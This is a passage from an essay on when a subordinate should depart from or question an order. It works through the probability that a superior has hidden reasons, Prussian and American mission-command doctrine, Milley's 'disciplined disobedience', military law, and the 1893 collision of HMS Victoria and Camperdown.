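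In practice, asking has drawbacks. The general may leave while the patrol waits for a reply, and the enemy may pick up the radio signal, which could lead to the contact the patrol was told to avoid. If there is an even chance that he will be gone, asking is worth only 4.3 points. If using the radio also does 5 points of harm on average, the patrol does better to stay silent and leave him alone. The men could also keep him in sight while they wait, if they can do so without being seen, since that breaks neither part of their order and leaves both choices open.

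The commander can answer usefully without revealing the secret, just by saying "Leave him." But the officer on the radio may not know about the talks either. If he tells the patrol to bring the general in, they will feel more confident without having learned anything about why the order was given. When only someone two or three ranks up knows the reason for an order, the question has to reach that person.

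### Facts the superior has already weighed

One of the men might argue that prisoners are valuable because they know where the guns are. The commander knew that too when he told the patrol not to take any. If the men weigh that value against the order, they count again a reason he has already weighed and found insufficient. Raz's neighbours would make the same mistake if they reopened the dispute over their fence.

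A subordinate who learns that his superior knew about the troubling fact should usually become more willing to obey. Suppose the commander had reports that the general liked to walk alone in these woods. If he had no hidden reason, he would then be less likely to ban prisoners so flatly, perhaps 10% of the time instead of 30%. If he gives the order anyway, the chance of a hidden reason rises from 5% to about 32%. The men thought the general's presence was their best argument for departing from the order, but the commander's knowledge of it is evidence that there is something they don't know.

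This holds only if the superior really did weigh the fact. He may have had the reports on his desk and not read them. A subordinate who doubts this can mention the fact when he asks for confirmation, which takes little effort and saves him from guessing.

Some facts are visible only to the subordinate. The commander can't have weighed the absence of the general's guards this morning, just as Jeremy's officer couldn't have weighed an engine that seized an hour ago, so the patrol isn't double counting when it takes that absence into account. But the patrol can't infer from this that the commander would have decided differently. Here, he would still have said no had he known the guards were missing.

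A subordinate can get further by thinking of several reasons the superior might have and asking whether any would still apply given the new fact. If the larger mast at Crassus's allied city had split from end to end, it would have been useless whether he wanted one long ram or two short ones, so the engineer would not have needed to know his plan. The absence of the general's guards removes only one possible reason for the patrol's order, the danger of a fight. The commander might also want to hide his men's presence in the area, or have nobody to spare for guarding prisoners, or have an informer on the general's staff. A patrol that thinks of these reasons will see that its discovery has made capture easier but not much safer.

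### The halt before Dunkirk

On 24 May 1940, German tanks were closing in on Dunkirk, the port through which the British army was about to escape, when Hitler forbade them to cross the river Aa. Heinz Guderian commanded the armoured corps that had led the advance. Guderian (1960), in *Erinnerungen eines Soldaten* ("Memoirs of a Soldier"), writes that nobody told his corps the reason, and that this made it hard to object. If a subordinate doesn't know whether he has to stop because of the ground, the state of the tanks or something else, he can't point out that his superior is mistaken about it.

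The next morning Guderian drove to Watten to check that his troops had halted, and found an SS unit crossing the river. Its commander, Sepp Dietrich, had taken a hill on the far bank. It was only 72 metres high, but the surrounding country was flat marsh, and Dietrich explained that anyone on the hill could look right down on his men. Guderian approved the decision and brought up an armoured division to support the advance, which was already heading for the towns beyond.

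Dietrich could see the hill, which Hitler, who had studied a map, may well have missed. But Dietrich did not know the reasons for the halt. According to HistoryNet, Hitler and some of his generals worried about tank losses and expected a stronger Allied counterattack, and Hermann Göring had asked for his air force to finish off the troops at Dunkirk. Hitler wanted the tanks to respect the line partly so that Göring's planes would have room to operate. Taking one low hill would hardly have used up the tanks, but it could have exposed Dietrich's men to German bombs. By Guderian's account, German aircraft had bombed one of his divisions and attacked his headquarters only five days earlier.

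Dietrich had a decent argument for taking the hill, but it did not justify anyone in pushing on towards the towns, because that advance went against the purpose of the order, whatever it was. A subordinate who departs from an order because of something only he can see should depart from it only as far as that fact requires.

People still disagree about why Hitler stopped the tanks. In an interview, Rees and Citino discuss the usual explanations, including a reluctance to strike a final blow that would rule out a settlement with Britain. HistoryNet dismisses the idea that he held back in the hope of peace. A corps commander had little chance of working out in an afternoon what people haven't settled after decades of study. Citino also warns that Hitler's former officers wrote much of the post-war literature blaming him for the army's failures, so Guderian's account needs to be read with that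 in mind.

The halt helped the British army escape, and from the German side it was probably a serious mistake. Hitler had reasons he did not pass on, but they were not good enough. The patrol should therefore estimate the chance that the superior has a *sound* hidden reason, which is lower than the chance that he has any hidden reason. How much lower depends on the superior's record.

Subordinates also withhold information from their superiors. After an earlier halt, on 17 May, a senior general let Guderian continue with "reconnaissance in force" as long as his headquarters stayed where it was. Guderian left it there, went forward himself, and kept in touch with it by field cable instead of radio so that the high command's own listening service could not locate him. A subordinate who deliberately hides the situation from his superiors has little ground to complain when their orders don't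 fit it.

### Assuming too much

A subordinate can also put too much faith in a hidden reason, as Rear-Admiral Albert Markham did in 1893 when he believed Tryon must have a plan. In July 1942 the British Admiralty ordered an Arctic convoy, PQ 17, to scatter. Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, feared that the German battleship *Tirpitz* would sink every ship if they stayed together, and he overruled nearly all his staff. Jack Broome, who commanded the convoy's close escort, took the urgency of the signals to mean that *Tirpitz* was about to appear, so he left with his destroyers to join the cruisers for the battle he expected. *Tirpitz* was still at anchor in Norway, and German aircraft and submarines sank 24 merchant ships, most of them after the convoy had scattered.

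The chance that a superior has an unstated reason is a much better argument for doing what an order says than for doing something extra. Broome correctly believed that Pound had a reason for the order to scatter, but he guessed the wrong one. The order did not require the destroyers to leave, and he withdrew them because of what he thought Pound knew. The patrol can allow for a hidden reason without guessing what it is, because it only has to leave the general alone.

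### Doubting the order and doubting whether to obey

Theologians had debated a similar kind of ignorance when they asked whether a subject may fight in a war that might be unjust. Adrian of Utrecht, who later became pope, held that a subject in doubt may not serve, even at his prince's command, because he would risk mortal sin. Vitoria replied that Adrian had confused doubt about whether the war is just with doubt about whether to serve in it. A lictor, the attendant who carried out a Roman magistrate's decrees, may doubt whether a sentence is just and still be certain he ought to carry it out.

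For example, the men on the patrol think it about 86% likely that capturing the general would be the right thing to do on all the facts, but they can still be confident that they should not do it, without having to persuade themselves that the order is wise.

Vitoria gives several reasons for his conclusion about war. He argues that a prince cannot and should not always explain himself, and that the state would be in grave danger if subjects refused to fight until he had convinced them the war was just. Subjects who stay at home may betray their country to the enemy, which he thinks is much worse than fighting despite a doubt. He adds that if the authorities began a war after public deliberation, that is enough proof for ordinary people that the war is just, unless it is quite certain that it is unjust.

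Vitoria's comparison of the risks leaves out the people on the other side. If the war is unjust, a soldier who fights in it kills people who have done nothing to deserve it, a wrong that the phrase "fighting despite a doubt" understates. The appeal to public deliberation is stronger, but only if the deliberation was real. Vitoria seems to recognise this, since he requires the prince to listen to opponents of the war and the councillors to examine its causes. Like Estlund's jailer, the soldier can rely on an examination carried out by others, but it must actually have taken place. A patrol has better grounds to trust that an order has a good unstated reason if it knows that its headquarters questions orders before sending them.

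Vitoria also limits what hidden reasons can excuse. He says a subject who is convinced that a war is unjust must refuse to fight, even if he is mistaken. Ignorance is also no defence when the signs of injustice are plain enough, and he gives the example of the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's orders. In *De iure belli ac pacis*, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius likewise says that subjects who believe a war is unjust should not serve. He treats subjects who are in doubt separately, and thinks it would be kind of a ruler to excuse them and charge them an extraordinary tax instead. Superiors who can't share their reasons could do something similar more often by giving the job to someone who isn't troubled by it.

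### Monday, Tuesday and the wrong play

An order that looks like a slip may also have an unstated reason. In Greenawalt's example, an employer writes "Monday" and her housekeeper thinks it 55% likely that she meant Tuesday. The other 45% includes the possibility that the employer changed the day on purpose, perhaps because she has guests coming on Tuesday and didn't think to mention them. Greenawalt notes that the employer could have prevented the problem by adding that this time she really did mean Monday.

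His suggestion that the housekeeper might still go on Monday makes sense if one wrong guess would cause more trouble than the other. Suppose, again only for illustration, that following a mistaken note causes 1 unit of trouble and "correcting" a note that was right causes 2. Going on Monday then causes 0.55 units on average, and going on Tuesday causes 0.90. The housekeeper should correct the note only if he is more than two-thirds sure that she made a mistake.

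One could say that the housekeeper still follows his employer's intentions when he keeps to her words, because she would rather he did so unless her mistake was clear. Greenawalt thinks this explanation is incomplete. She may not realise how often she makes slips, or how much she dislikes having them corrected, so the policy she would announce might not be the one that works best between them. Greenawalt adds that a housekeeper who has to go on working for her has more reason to keep to her words than someone carrying out a single errand. But if the instruction is very important, the housekeeper might serve her best by doing what he thinks she meant and risking her anger.

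The housekeeper might also treat the day as his to choose and go when the meat is fresher. That seems reasonable when the evidence really is balanced, though he should be wary if treating it as his choice always happens to suit him.

In another of Greenawalt's examples, the subordinate is sure what her superior wants but should still follow the order as given. At a vital point in a basketball game, a new coach shouts the number of an unpromising play, which is close to the number of a much better one. Cheryl has played for this coach before and knows the coach mixes up numbers under stress, so she is certain the coach meant the better play. But the team has no time-outs left, and the other players, who don't know the coach's habits, will run the play they heard. Cheryl should run it with them, because the better play won't work if only she runs it.

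She has context here that she hasn't shared and has no time to share. If the coach could stop and think, she would presumably rather have all five players run a mediocre play than have four run it while the fifth tries to run a good one. Soldiers in a large attack are often in the same position. Even when they are right about what their general meant to say, the units on either side of them have only his words to go by.

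Greenawalt also imagines a team on which everyone except one player understands an instruction, and the others realise that he will get it wrong. They should adapt to what he is about to do. If they do, the whole team departs from the instruction, including the player who thinks he is following it.

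## How do armies tell subordinates when to depart from a task?

Officers in battle often have no time to consider whether an order has a reason they don't know about, and sometimes they can't reach anyone to ask. Many armies therefore try to settle in advance how much a subordinate may change. They do this through *mission command*. Lash's *Mission Command and Intelligent Disobedience* quotes the British Army's 2022 doctrine: "Mission command tells a commander's subordinates what to achieve and why, but not how."

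### Moltke's rule

Mission command is a Prussian idea. In 1858 Helmuth von Moltke, the new head of the general staff, watched its annual war games and was appalled at how long and detailed the officers' written orders were. He told them that an order should as a rule contain only what the subordinate cannot decide for himself in pursuing his goal. The historian Jörg Muth, who recounts this in The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, considers it still the clearest definition of mission command. Officers argued over the idea for thirty years. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) dates the idea's official adoption to a German regulation of 1888, and explains that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and could react faster if they were free to decide.

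In a German military journal in 1907 (translated by Tactical Notebook), Clemens Spohn gave the example of an attacking regiment whose colonel sees a threat on the left. Spohn would have the colonel tell his third battalion only to cover the regiment's left flank. An order to occupy Cherry Hill and cover the left flank may suit the moment, and may even match what the battalion's commander had planned. But once the regiment moves forward, holding the hill may no longer protect its flank. If so, the battalion's commander can't obey both parts of the order, because he has to leave the hill to keep the flank covered.

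In another example, a colonel needs a small wood so that his troops can come safely out of a narrow pass. He should order a battalion to take possession of the wood, not to attack it. The enemy may already be leaving, and an attack could start a bloody fight over ground the battalion could have occupied without fighting.

Spohn blamed superiors for the trouble such orders cause. He assumed that no intelligent officer clings to the exact wording of an order in battle, but concluded (in Tactical Notebook's translation) that no superior may use this as an excuse to order more than the situation demands.

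By 1933 the German army's manual was also warning soldiers of every rank that doing nothing would count against them more heavily than "any error in the choice of means" (quoted in Clark, *The Intelligently Disobedient Soldier*). An American manual of 1941 contained a similar warning. Gellius's stricter wise men had blamed only the subordinate who departs from his orders and fails. Under these manuals, an officer could also be blamed for keeping to his orders while an opportunity passed. But the German manual's leniency covers only errors in the choice of means, so an officer who pursues an end of his own can't appeal to it.

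American officers had studied the Prussians since the 1870s. Patterson, in *Commander's Intent*, traces how the idea of telling subordinates what the commander intends passed into the US Army's first formal doctrine in 1905. Those regulations advised commanders to avoid detail when the situation might change before an order arrived, and to "leave open the means to be employed". Patterson also found that the Germans told subordinate headquarters only as much about the senior commander's intentions as those headquarters needed, partly for secrecy and partly because they feared that knowing too much would distract people or damage morale. The current American manual calls for sharing intent much more widely, so that soldiers two levels down understand and remember what their commander is trying to do.

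### Writing an order that can bend

The U.S. Army manual defines a commander's intent as an expression of "the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state". The intent should help subordinates achieve the results the commander wants "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Wavell Room (2021) quotes a British field manual that defines it more simply as a statement of the outcome the commander wishes to accomplish.

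Suppose a battalion commander intends to destroy an enemy force before it reaches a bridge. He tells A Company: "Seize Hill 101 by 6:00 to stop the enemy escaping south. Do not cross the stream without my permission. B Company will attack Hill 102 at 6:30."

A Company's task is to seize Hill 101, and the purpose is to stop the enemy escaping south. If the company commander finds that trees on the hill hide the road south, he can move to a nearby ridge that overlooks it, as long as he stays on his side of the stream. If the enemy starts to escape north instead, his task no longer serves its purpose, and he has to think about what the battalion is trying to do. The order requires him to ask before chasing them across the stream.

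A commander can set a limit like the stream for a reason he can't explain. He may have scouts hiding on the far bank and not want to mention them in an order the enemy could capture. The patrol that came across the enemy general was given limits but no purpose, so its members could only guess why they should leave him alone. A commander who can't reveal his purpose can still make clear which instructions leave no room for initiative.

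The US manual calls the subordinate's part in this *disciplined initiative*. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation, then act to achieve their commander's intent and report when they can. They are "required, not just permitted," to do this. They should consider whether acting would further the higher commander's intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. If there is time, they should first try to contact their commander and recommend a course of action. If they can't reach him, or an opportunity is about to disappear, the manual says they "must depart from their orders".

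The manual adds that a subordinate who is unsure whether to call or to act should act, if he can do so within the commander's intent. This applies to doubt about whether there is time to call. It doesn't tell him to act when he doubts whether his plan is within that intent, so it doesn't contradict Aquinas's advice to keep to the letter when in doubt.

The duty to report protects the commander as well as the subordinate. Once the commander knows that A Company has moved to the ridge, he can warn B Company, redirect his artillery or order A Company back. The manual also encourages subordinates, where possible, to say what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. This takes less of his time than a request for permission and still lets him stop them. In 1940, Guderian instead hid his whereabouts from his own high command.

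Mission command gives subordinates varying degrees of freedom. The manual allows tighter control when many units have to act together, as in river crossings and air assaults, and more initiative in a pursuit. Even under tight control, subordinates are still expected to deal with unexpected problems when their orders stop making sense.

### Hill 101 and Hill 102

In May 2017 General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, told an audience in Washington that soldiers need to know when to disobey. *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports his example. A commander orders a young officer to seize Hill 101 and tells him the purpose is to destroy the enemy. When the officer gets there, he sees that the enemy is on Hill 102. Milley said the officer should take Hill 102 and "shouldn't have to call back" to ask. He called this "disciplined disobedience",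 as opposed to the "willy-nilly" kind.

The answer seems obvious because Milley gives the commander no reason to want Hill 101 except to destroy the enemy there. But suppose that, as in the battalion's order above, B Company is due to attack Hill 102 at 6:30. If the officer leads his men up Hill 102 at 6:15, artillery fire meant to prepare for B Company's attack may land on them, and B Company may mistake them for the enemy. He also leaves Hill 101 empty, so if his commander wanted it in order to block the road south, the enemy can now escape that way.

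The subordinate can't see any of this from his position. The enemy seems to be on the wrong hill, but his commander may have expected it there. Before he moves, he needs to know who else is fighting nearby and what their orders are. Under the US manual, he should weigh the risk to the wider operation as well as the commander's intent, but Milley's example covers only the intent.

Moltke's rule gives the officer another reason to hesitate. If his commander puts into an order only what a subordinate can't work out for himself, then naming Hill 101 suggests that something about the hill matters. The name is much weaker evidence of this if the commander specifies everything out of habit, as Milley thought his own army did. So an officer in an army that micromanages has more reason to treat a detail as unimportant, but less reason to expect approval if he ignores it.

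Milley's remark about not calling back also goes further than the manual his army published two years later, which recommends calling when there is time. He had in mind a future war in which junior officers often couldn't reach headquarters, and he wanted them to stop asking permission for everything. That may well be a good habit to teach, but if the radio works and the enemy is staying put, calling takes a minute and may keep the officer from attacking a hill assigned to someone else.

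If the radio is dead, the subordinate could occupy Hill 101, see whether he can fire on the enemy from there, and send someone to look for a neighbouring unit. He has a much stronger case for attacking Hill 102 at once if the enemy is packing up and he knows no other unit is within reach.

If the example works as Milley describes it, "disobey" is the wrong word. The officer departs from his task, but his order included the task's purpose, and doctrine requires him to act when the task no longer serves that purpose. He would fail in his duty by staying on an empty hill. He would be disobeying if he understood that his commander had known where the enemy was and wanted Hill 101 anyway, or if he called, was told "Stay on 101," and went to Hill 102 regardless.

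Milley's word, "disobedience," has some merit. It reminds the officer that he is setting aside something a superior specified and may have to explain himself, while "depart" can make this sound unimportant. Some scholars also use "disobedience" broadly. Inkstick's *Unmaking Modern Strategy* describes Eric Hundman's typology of military disobedience, which includes "refining" an order along with defying it, obeying it grudgingly and leaving the military. But Hundman studies subordinates who resist an explicit order because they judge it inappropriate, and Milley's officer need not be resisting anyone. Using the same word for serving a commander's purpose and for overruling his decision may make it harder for soldiers to tell the two apart.

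The phrase "intelligent disobedience", which Clark takes from a book by Ira Chaleff, has the same drawback. Chaleff's model is a guide dog who sees a car coming and refuses when her blind owner tells her to cross the road. Both are comfortable with the refusal because she was trained partly to avoid danger, so it seems odd to call it disobedience. She also only has to stay on the kerb, which is unlikely to upset anyone else's plans. Milley's officer starts an attack that nobody ordered, and needs to know much more than the dog does.

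### What the law counts as disobedience

In the United States, Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice covers willful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer, which the Manual for Courts-Martial explains as an intentional defiance of authority. Forgetting an order doesn't count, though it may be an offence under another article. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 also covers people who are reckless about whether they are disobeying a command. An officer ordered to Hill 101 who goes to Hill 102 because he sincerely believes the order's purpose requires it has not intentionally defied authority. Under the British wording, however, a prosecutor could still ask whether he realised that his commander might really want Hill 101 and unreasonably took the chance.

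Germany's military penal code, the *Wehrstrafgesetz (WStG)*, defines an order as an instruction to behave in a particular way, given by a military superior with a claim to obedience. Among other things, it punishes soldiers who persist in not following an order after a superior has repeated it. This fits well with the duty to report, because the officer who reports that he is on Hill 102 gives his commander the chance to repeat the order. If the commander repeats it and the officer stays there, he can no longer say that he was only interpreting it.

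In a judgment of 21 June 2005, Germany's Federal Administrative Court considered what kind of obedience soldiers owe. Major Pfaff had refused in April 2003 to keep working on a military software project because he believed the war in Iraq was illegal and his superior couldn't rule out that the software would support it. Hebeler, in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten* ("The Conflict between the Soldier's Duty of Obedience and Freedom of Conscience"), recounts that Pfaff took his dilemma to a military chaplain, an army doctor and parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, among others. A lower court demoted him to captain. Both Pfaff and the armed forces' attorney appealed. According to *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* (2006), the attorney wanted him expelled.

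The Federal Administrative Court acquitted him. *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden und der Freiheit zum Ungehorsam* ("On the Duty of Peace and the Freedom to Disobey"; Narr, 2006) quotes the court's statement that the law does not demand "blind" or "unconditional" obedience. The Soldiers Act requires soldiers to carry out orders completely, conscientiously and without delay. Hebeler explains that "conscientiously" refers to the model of a *mitdenkender Soldat*, a soldier who thinks along with his orders.

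The Pfaff ruling fits the idea that obeying an order takes thought, but it doesn't establish when a subordinate should depart from a task. Pfaff refused to contribute at all to what his superiors wanted, rather than looking for a better way to do it, and he won because the constitution protects freedom of conscience. Hebeler denies that the judgment lets soldiers refuse any order they dislike. The conflict has to be serious and go to the core of the person, and the army can respond by offering the soldier other work.

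The German defence ministry read the ruling narrowly. *Leitfaden der Bundeswehr zum Umgang mit Gewissensentscheidungen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2006) records a parliamentary exchange about the ministry's guidance. Opposition members quoted a passage saying that legal doubts about a security policy decision do not release soldiers from their duty to obey. The government replied that they had taken the passage out of context and that the guidance went on to discuss conscience in detail. The court has not protected every refusal since the ruling. In *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025), it upheld the dismissal of a soldier who had repeatedly refused orders to get vaccinated against COVID-19.

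### Armies that preach initiative and punish it

*Three Things the Army Chief of Staff Wants You to Know* (Barno and Bensahel, 2017) quotes Milley as admitting that his army preached its doctrine of mission command but didn't "necessarily practice it on a day-to-day basis". He doubted that officers who had spent years following detailed regulations would suddenly start to use their judgment in combat.

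Subordinates have good reason to be careful. Ryan Scott, an army captain writing for the Modern War Institute after an earlier speech by Milley, says that he and his peers had usually been afraid to take the initiative. Scott thinks officers are less willing to take risks because their commanders can give only a limited number of top ratings. Michael Symanski, a retired major general, writes in another Modern War Institute article that people celebrate a successful maverick as brilliant and condemn one who fails as a "reckless fool". Suppose that departing from a useless order works three times in four. The army may gain a great deal if its officers take that risk, but an officer who expects mild praise for success and the end of his career for failure will probably stay on Hill 101.

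According to the manual, commanders should accept good-faith mistakes in training so that subordinates learn to act before lives depend on it. That helps only if commanders stay as tolerant in war, when mistakes kill people. Symanski also worries about coordination. He warns that a subordinate's disobedience can "disastrously bewilder his commander" and says a battlefield has room for only one maverick at a time. If two companies both leave their tasks to seize the same opportunity, each may be counting on the other to have stayed in place.

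The historical case for initiative is also weaker than its admirers suggest. Muth considers the German system superior and wants the US Army to adopt its spirit in full, along with the way Germany chose and educated its officers. Clark is more cautious. He points out that people recorded many good examples from the German campaign of 1940 but few bad ones, and that the habit of intelligent disobedience probably took hold only in elite units. His own example is a sergeant who pressed on after crossing the Meuse despite orders to halt. But the sergeant first won permission from an officer who had told him to dig in.

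American officers were still arguing in 2025 about what the doctrine means. War Room (2025) points out that the US Army's definition of mission command no longer mentions the commander. The 2012 definition referred to initiative "within the commander's intent", but the 2019 one refers to decisions "appropriate to the situation". The rest of the manual still ties initiative to the commander's intent, though someone who learned only the definition could miss that.

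Technology may be weakening the original argument for mission command, since a general can now watch a squad through a helmet camera. Major Salvatore Corrado argues in a 2025 thesis, summarised on Air University's *Mission Command* page, that the flood of data from modern command systems can erode disciplined initiative and trust between levels of command. The same page describes a proposal by a writer named Catt that subordinates should be able to ask an AI system why it made a recommendation, so that they can check the recommendation against the senior commander's intent before they use lethal force.

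### From a hill to a policy

Some officers would extend the logic of Hill 102 to whole wars. *What Discord Follows* (Cohn, Margulies and Robinson, 2019) responds to Andrew Milburn, who argued that an officer who follows mission command to its conclusion will sometimes have to work out the higher purpose, even if that means redefining the mission. Milburn also thought officers should resist when Congress fails to oversee foreign policy properly, which goes well beyond refusing manifestly unlawful orders.

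Cohn and colleagues accept that officers may modify or ignore a task that defeats its own purpose, and that at some point conscience comes before a lawful order. They object when an officer disobeys because he thinks the purpose itself is wrong for the country. In a democracy, elected civilians set that purpose, and neither the Constitution nor an officer's oath gives the military a right to overrule them. If officers could decide when a cause was coherent enough to die for, they would in effect be deciding what the national interest is. Cohn and colleagues add that the military's own interests might influence that decision, as they have in more than one coup.

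The case for taking Hill 102 depends on the officer seeing something his commander can't. A general who opposes a war may know more than the president about how many lives will be lost, but he has no such advantage in judging whether the country should accept those losses. The US manual tells subordinates to understand the intent of commanders two levels above them. It doesn't tell a captain to consider the aims of the war or whether those aims are good for the nation. Without some limit of this kind, he could justify nearly any departure from his orders.

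Milburn has a better point about politicians who never make their purpose clear. A general with vague instructions has to interpret them, and he may have to choose between aims that his government has not reconciled. But under the manual, whether to act without asking depends mainly on urgency, and a general who is unsure what his government wants from a war can usually ask.

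## What happened when officers had to guess what an order meant?

An officer who can ask what an order means may still not ask. On the afternoon of 22 June 1893, eleven large warships of Britain's Mediterranean Fleet were steaming in two columns towards their anchorage off Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon. Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon, the commander-in-chief, led six ships in *Victoria*, and his deputy, Rear-Admiral Albert Markham, led the other five in *Camperdown*. Tryon needed to turn the fleet round, so he ordered the columns to turn towards each other, with each ship following the one ahead.

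### Twelve hundred yards

The columns were six cables (1,200 yards) apart. In a normal fleet turn, each leading ship reversed course on a circle about 800 yards across, so two ships turning inwards would use up about 1,600 yards between them. Starting 2,000 yards apart would have left the 400-yard gap Tryon wanted. From 1,200 yards, they could not both complete a normal turn without crossing each other's path. Even with their tightest circles, about 600 yards across, they would have finished with no gap.

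Staff Commander Hawkins-Smith advised a distance of eight cables and Tryon agreed, but the signal that went up was for six, according to an official statement printed in the Manawatu Herald's *Loss of the Victoria*. When an officer pointed this out, Tryon replied, "Let it remain." Hawkins-Smith later testified that the turn needed about ten cables, according to *The Victoria Courtmartial*, a cabled summary of the evidence in the South Canterbury Times.

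A popular explanation at the time was that Tryon had confused the radius of the turning circle with its diameter. If each ship had needed only 400 yards, two turns would have used 800 and left the 400 he wanted. The arithmetic fits, but nobody has established what he was thinking.

### "What are you waiting for?"

Markham, who was getting over a fever, had missed the discussion on board *Victoria*. The turn immediately looked impossible to him. Castuk, an officer who watched from *Nile*, the ship behind *Victoria*, recalls the scene in *Rammed by Camperdown* (1926). Instead of repeating Tryon's flags at full height, Markham kept them halfway up to show that he had seen the signal but not understood it. He also prepared a semaphore message, quoted by Williams in *Admiral Albert Markham Part 4*, to ask whether Tryon really wished the columns to turn as the flags indicated.

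Markham never sent it, because Tryon first signalled him by semaphore, "What are you waiting for?" Tryon then flew *Camperdown*'s pennants, which Castuk describes as a mild reprimand of a junior officer in front of the whole fleet. Markham acknowledged the order, and both columns began to turn.

He told the court-martial that he had expected *Victoria* to circle outside his own column, which would have been safe. He had some grounds for this. The signal book had no signal for the whole manoeuvre, so Tryon combined two, each ending with the words "preserving the order of the fleet". When two columns reverse course without crossing, the one on the right ends up on the left, just as two people walking side by side change places if both turn round. If "order" meant that the right-hand column should still be on the right, one column had to pass outside the other.

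Tryon also often didn't explain his orders beforehand. In testimony printed in The Spectator's *The New Doctrine of Discipline*, Markham said he had hardly known the purpose of many manoeuvres at the time. Tryon would ask him afterwards whether he had understood the reason, and explain it if he said no.

A good deal of evidence also went against Markham's reading of the order. When the court pressed him, he admitted that he had never seen a manoeuvre like the one he expected, according to *The Victoria Court Martial*, in the South Canterbury Times. During the turn he watched the signals showing the position of *Victoria*'s helm, and they indicated that she was turning as sharply as she could, which is not how a ship begins a wide circle. *Camperdown*'s captain, Charles Johnstone, eventually conceded that he had started the turn without understanding how it could end well.

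Markham testified that he had felt no anxiety because he had full confidence in Tryon. But *The Victoria Courtmartial*, in The Press, reports that his navigating lieutenant, Barr, remembered him saying, "We have got to do it; Tryon means it," as he sent the crew to their collision stations. Barr's evidence makes it sound as if Markham decided to obey first and became sure of his reading of the signal later. He probably did not invent that reading for the trial, though. Most of the other captains agreed that the turn was dangerous unless *Victoria* meant to circle outside, and the South Canterbury Times reported that one of them, Captain Acland, supported Markham's reading.

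The president of the court put it to Markham that the signal book allowed only one interpretation. Markham answered that his interpretation was safe and the other was dangerous. Fuller's housemaid reasons in a similar way when she decides that "drop everything" can't include the baby. She assumes that her master is sensible and concludes that he doesn't want her to do what he literally said. Markham also assumed that Tryon was sensible, but he concluded that the literal order must be safe and carried it out, though it had alarmed him.

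Other officers also waited. *Victoria*'s captain, Maurice Bourke, asked Tryon three times for permission to reverse the engines before he got it. He told the court that he would have reversed without orders if Tryon had not been present. Captain Gerard Noel of *Nile* had asked *Victoria* to repeat the signal because he thought the turn was impossible. According to the Taranaki Herald's *Foundering of H.M.S. Victoria*, he hoped until the last moment that Markham would disobey.

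*Camperdown*'s ram tore into *Victoria* below the waterline. She capsized within a quarter of an hour, and 358 men died, including Tryon.

In those last minutes Tryon, who still hoped to run the ship ashore, signalled the other ships not to send boats. Noel and Captain Jenkins of *Collingwood* lowered theirs anyway and picked up many of the survivors. Hardly anyone argued afterwards about whether the two captains had been right.

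### The memorandum

In May, weeks before the collision, Tryon wrote the fleet a memorandum on the limits of obedience. The Spectator, a London weekly, printed parts of it during the trial. Tryon wrote that every order for moving ships carried an understood condition, "With due regard to the safety of her Majesty's ships." If literal obedience would cause a collision with a friendly ship, the captain was to avoid the danger, "while the object of the order should be attained if possible."

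This is an unusually clear example of an implied condition, and the superior had even written it down. If Markham expected a collision, the order, correctly understood, did not require him to turn. Keeping *Camperdown* on her course would have departed from the signal without disobeying the order. The columns could still have achieved the order's purpose by moving further apart and then turning.

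Reports differ on what Markham said when the court asked him about this. The South Canterbury Times reported that he said he forgot the memorandum. In another version, he said he had not been thinking of it exactly, but of the safety of his ship.

Johnstone had remembered it, and told the court that it had no bearing on the case. He argued that a competent commander had given the order and had probably planned it carefully, so it would be extremely dangerous to act against it on the spur of the moment. If Tryon had meant to circle outside, any other movement by *Camperdown* would have ruined his plan and might itself have caused a collision. The Spectator called this a final answer to anyone who thought Markham should have disregarded the order.

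That is a good argument against improvising in the middle of a turn, but not against leaving the signal halfway up. Until Markham acknowledged the order, Tryon could expect him not to turn, so holding back would not have disrupted a manoeuvre already under way. During exercises in 1890, Tryon had ordered the same manoeuvre, and the officer in Markham's position, Admiral Tracey, declined to acknowledge it until it was too late to carry out, so Tryon cancelled it. Markham couldn't have waited indefinitely, because the fleet was heading for the shore, but he had time to send a question he had already written.

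Even after deciding to obey, Markham could have carried out the order more safely. *Camperdown* used only 28 of a possible 34 degrees of helm and did not use her screws to help her turn. According to Barr, she could have turned in less than 600 yards with full helm and her screws, but "that would not have been performing the evolution." Markham could have seen, without knowing which way Tryon meant *Victoria* to go, that a tighter turn would leave her more room whether she went outside or came inwards.

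The memorandum released a captain who believed that a collision was coming, but Markham had talked himself out of believing it, and better wording could not have prevented that. The Spectator observed that Tryon had not allowed for officers who would refuse to believe him capable of so bad a mistake. Tryon had encouraged this trust, because each time he ordered something baffling and explained it afterwards, he gave Markham another reason to think that such signals were sound. Noel testified that Tryon's manoeuvres were often obscure but never dangerous. The captain of another ship, *Phaeton*, said, however, that Tryon had made similar mistakes before, and an officer who knew that should have trusted him less.

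So Markham had better evidence of a hidden reason than most subordinates get. But the earlier calculation about hidden reasons favoured obeying because departing from the order risked far more, whereas here obeying risked two battleships.

### Two precedents

The court-martial, which sat at Malta from 17 to 27 July 1893, formally tried Bourke and *Victoria*'s other survivors and acquitted them all. It found that Tryon's order had caused the collision. It regretted that Markham had not sent his query, but held that it would be "fatal to the best interests of the service" to blame him for obeying an admiral who was present. *The Victoria Disaster* in the Otago Witness gives that wording; another version leaves out "best".

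The court's regret that Markham did not ask is consistent enough with its refusal to blame him for obeying, since asking is not disobeying. But the court avoided the harder question of what he should have done if Tryon had answered yes. Its reason for sparing him was also mostly concern about what would happen to the navy if a court said that an officer ought to have disobeyed. Gellius's stricter wise men had the same worry about precedent.

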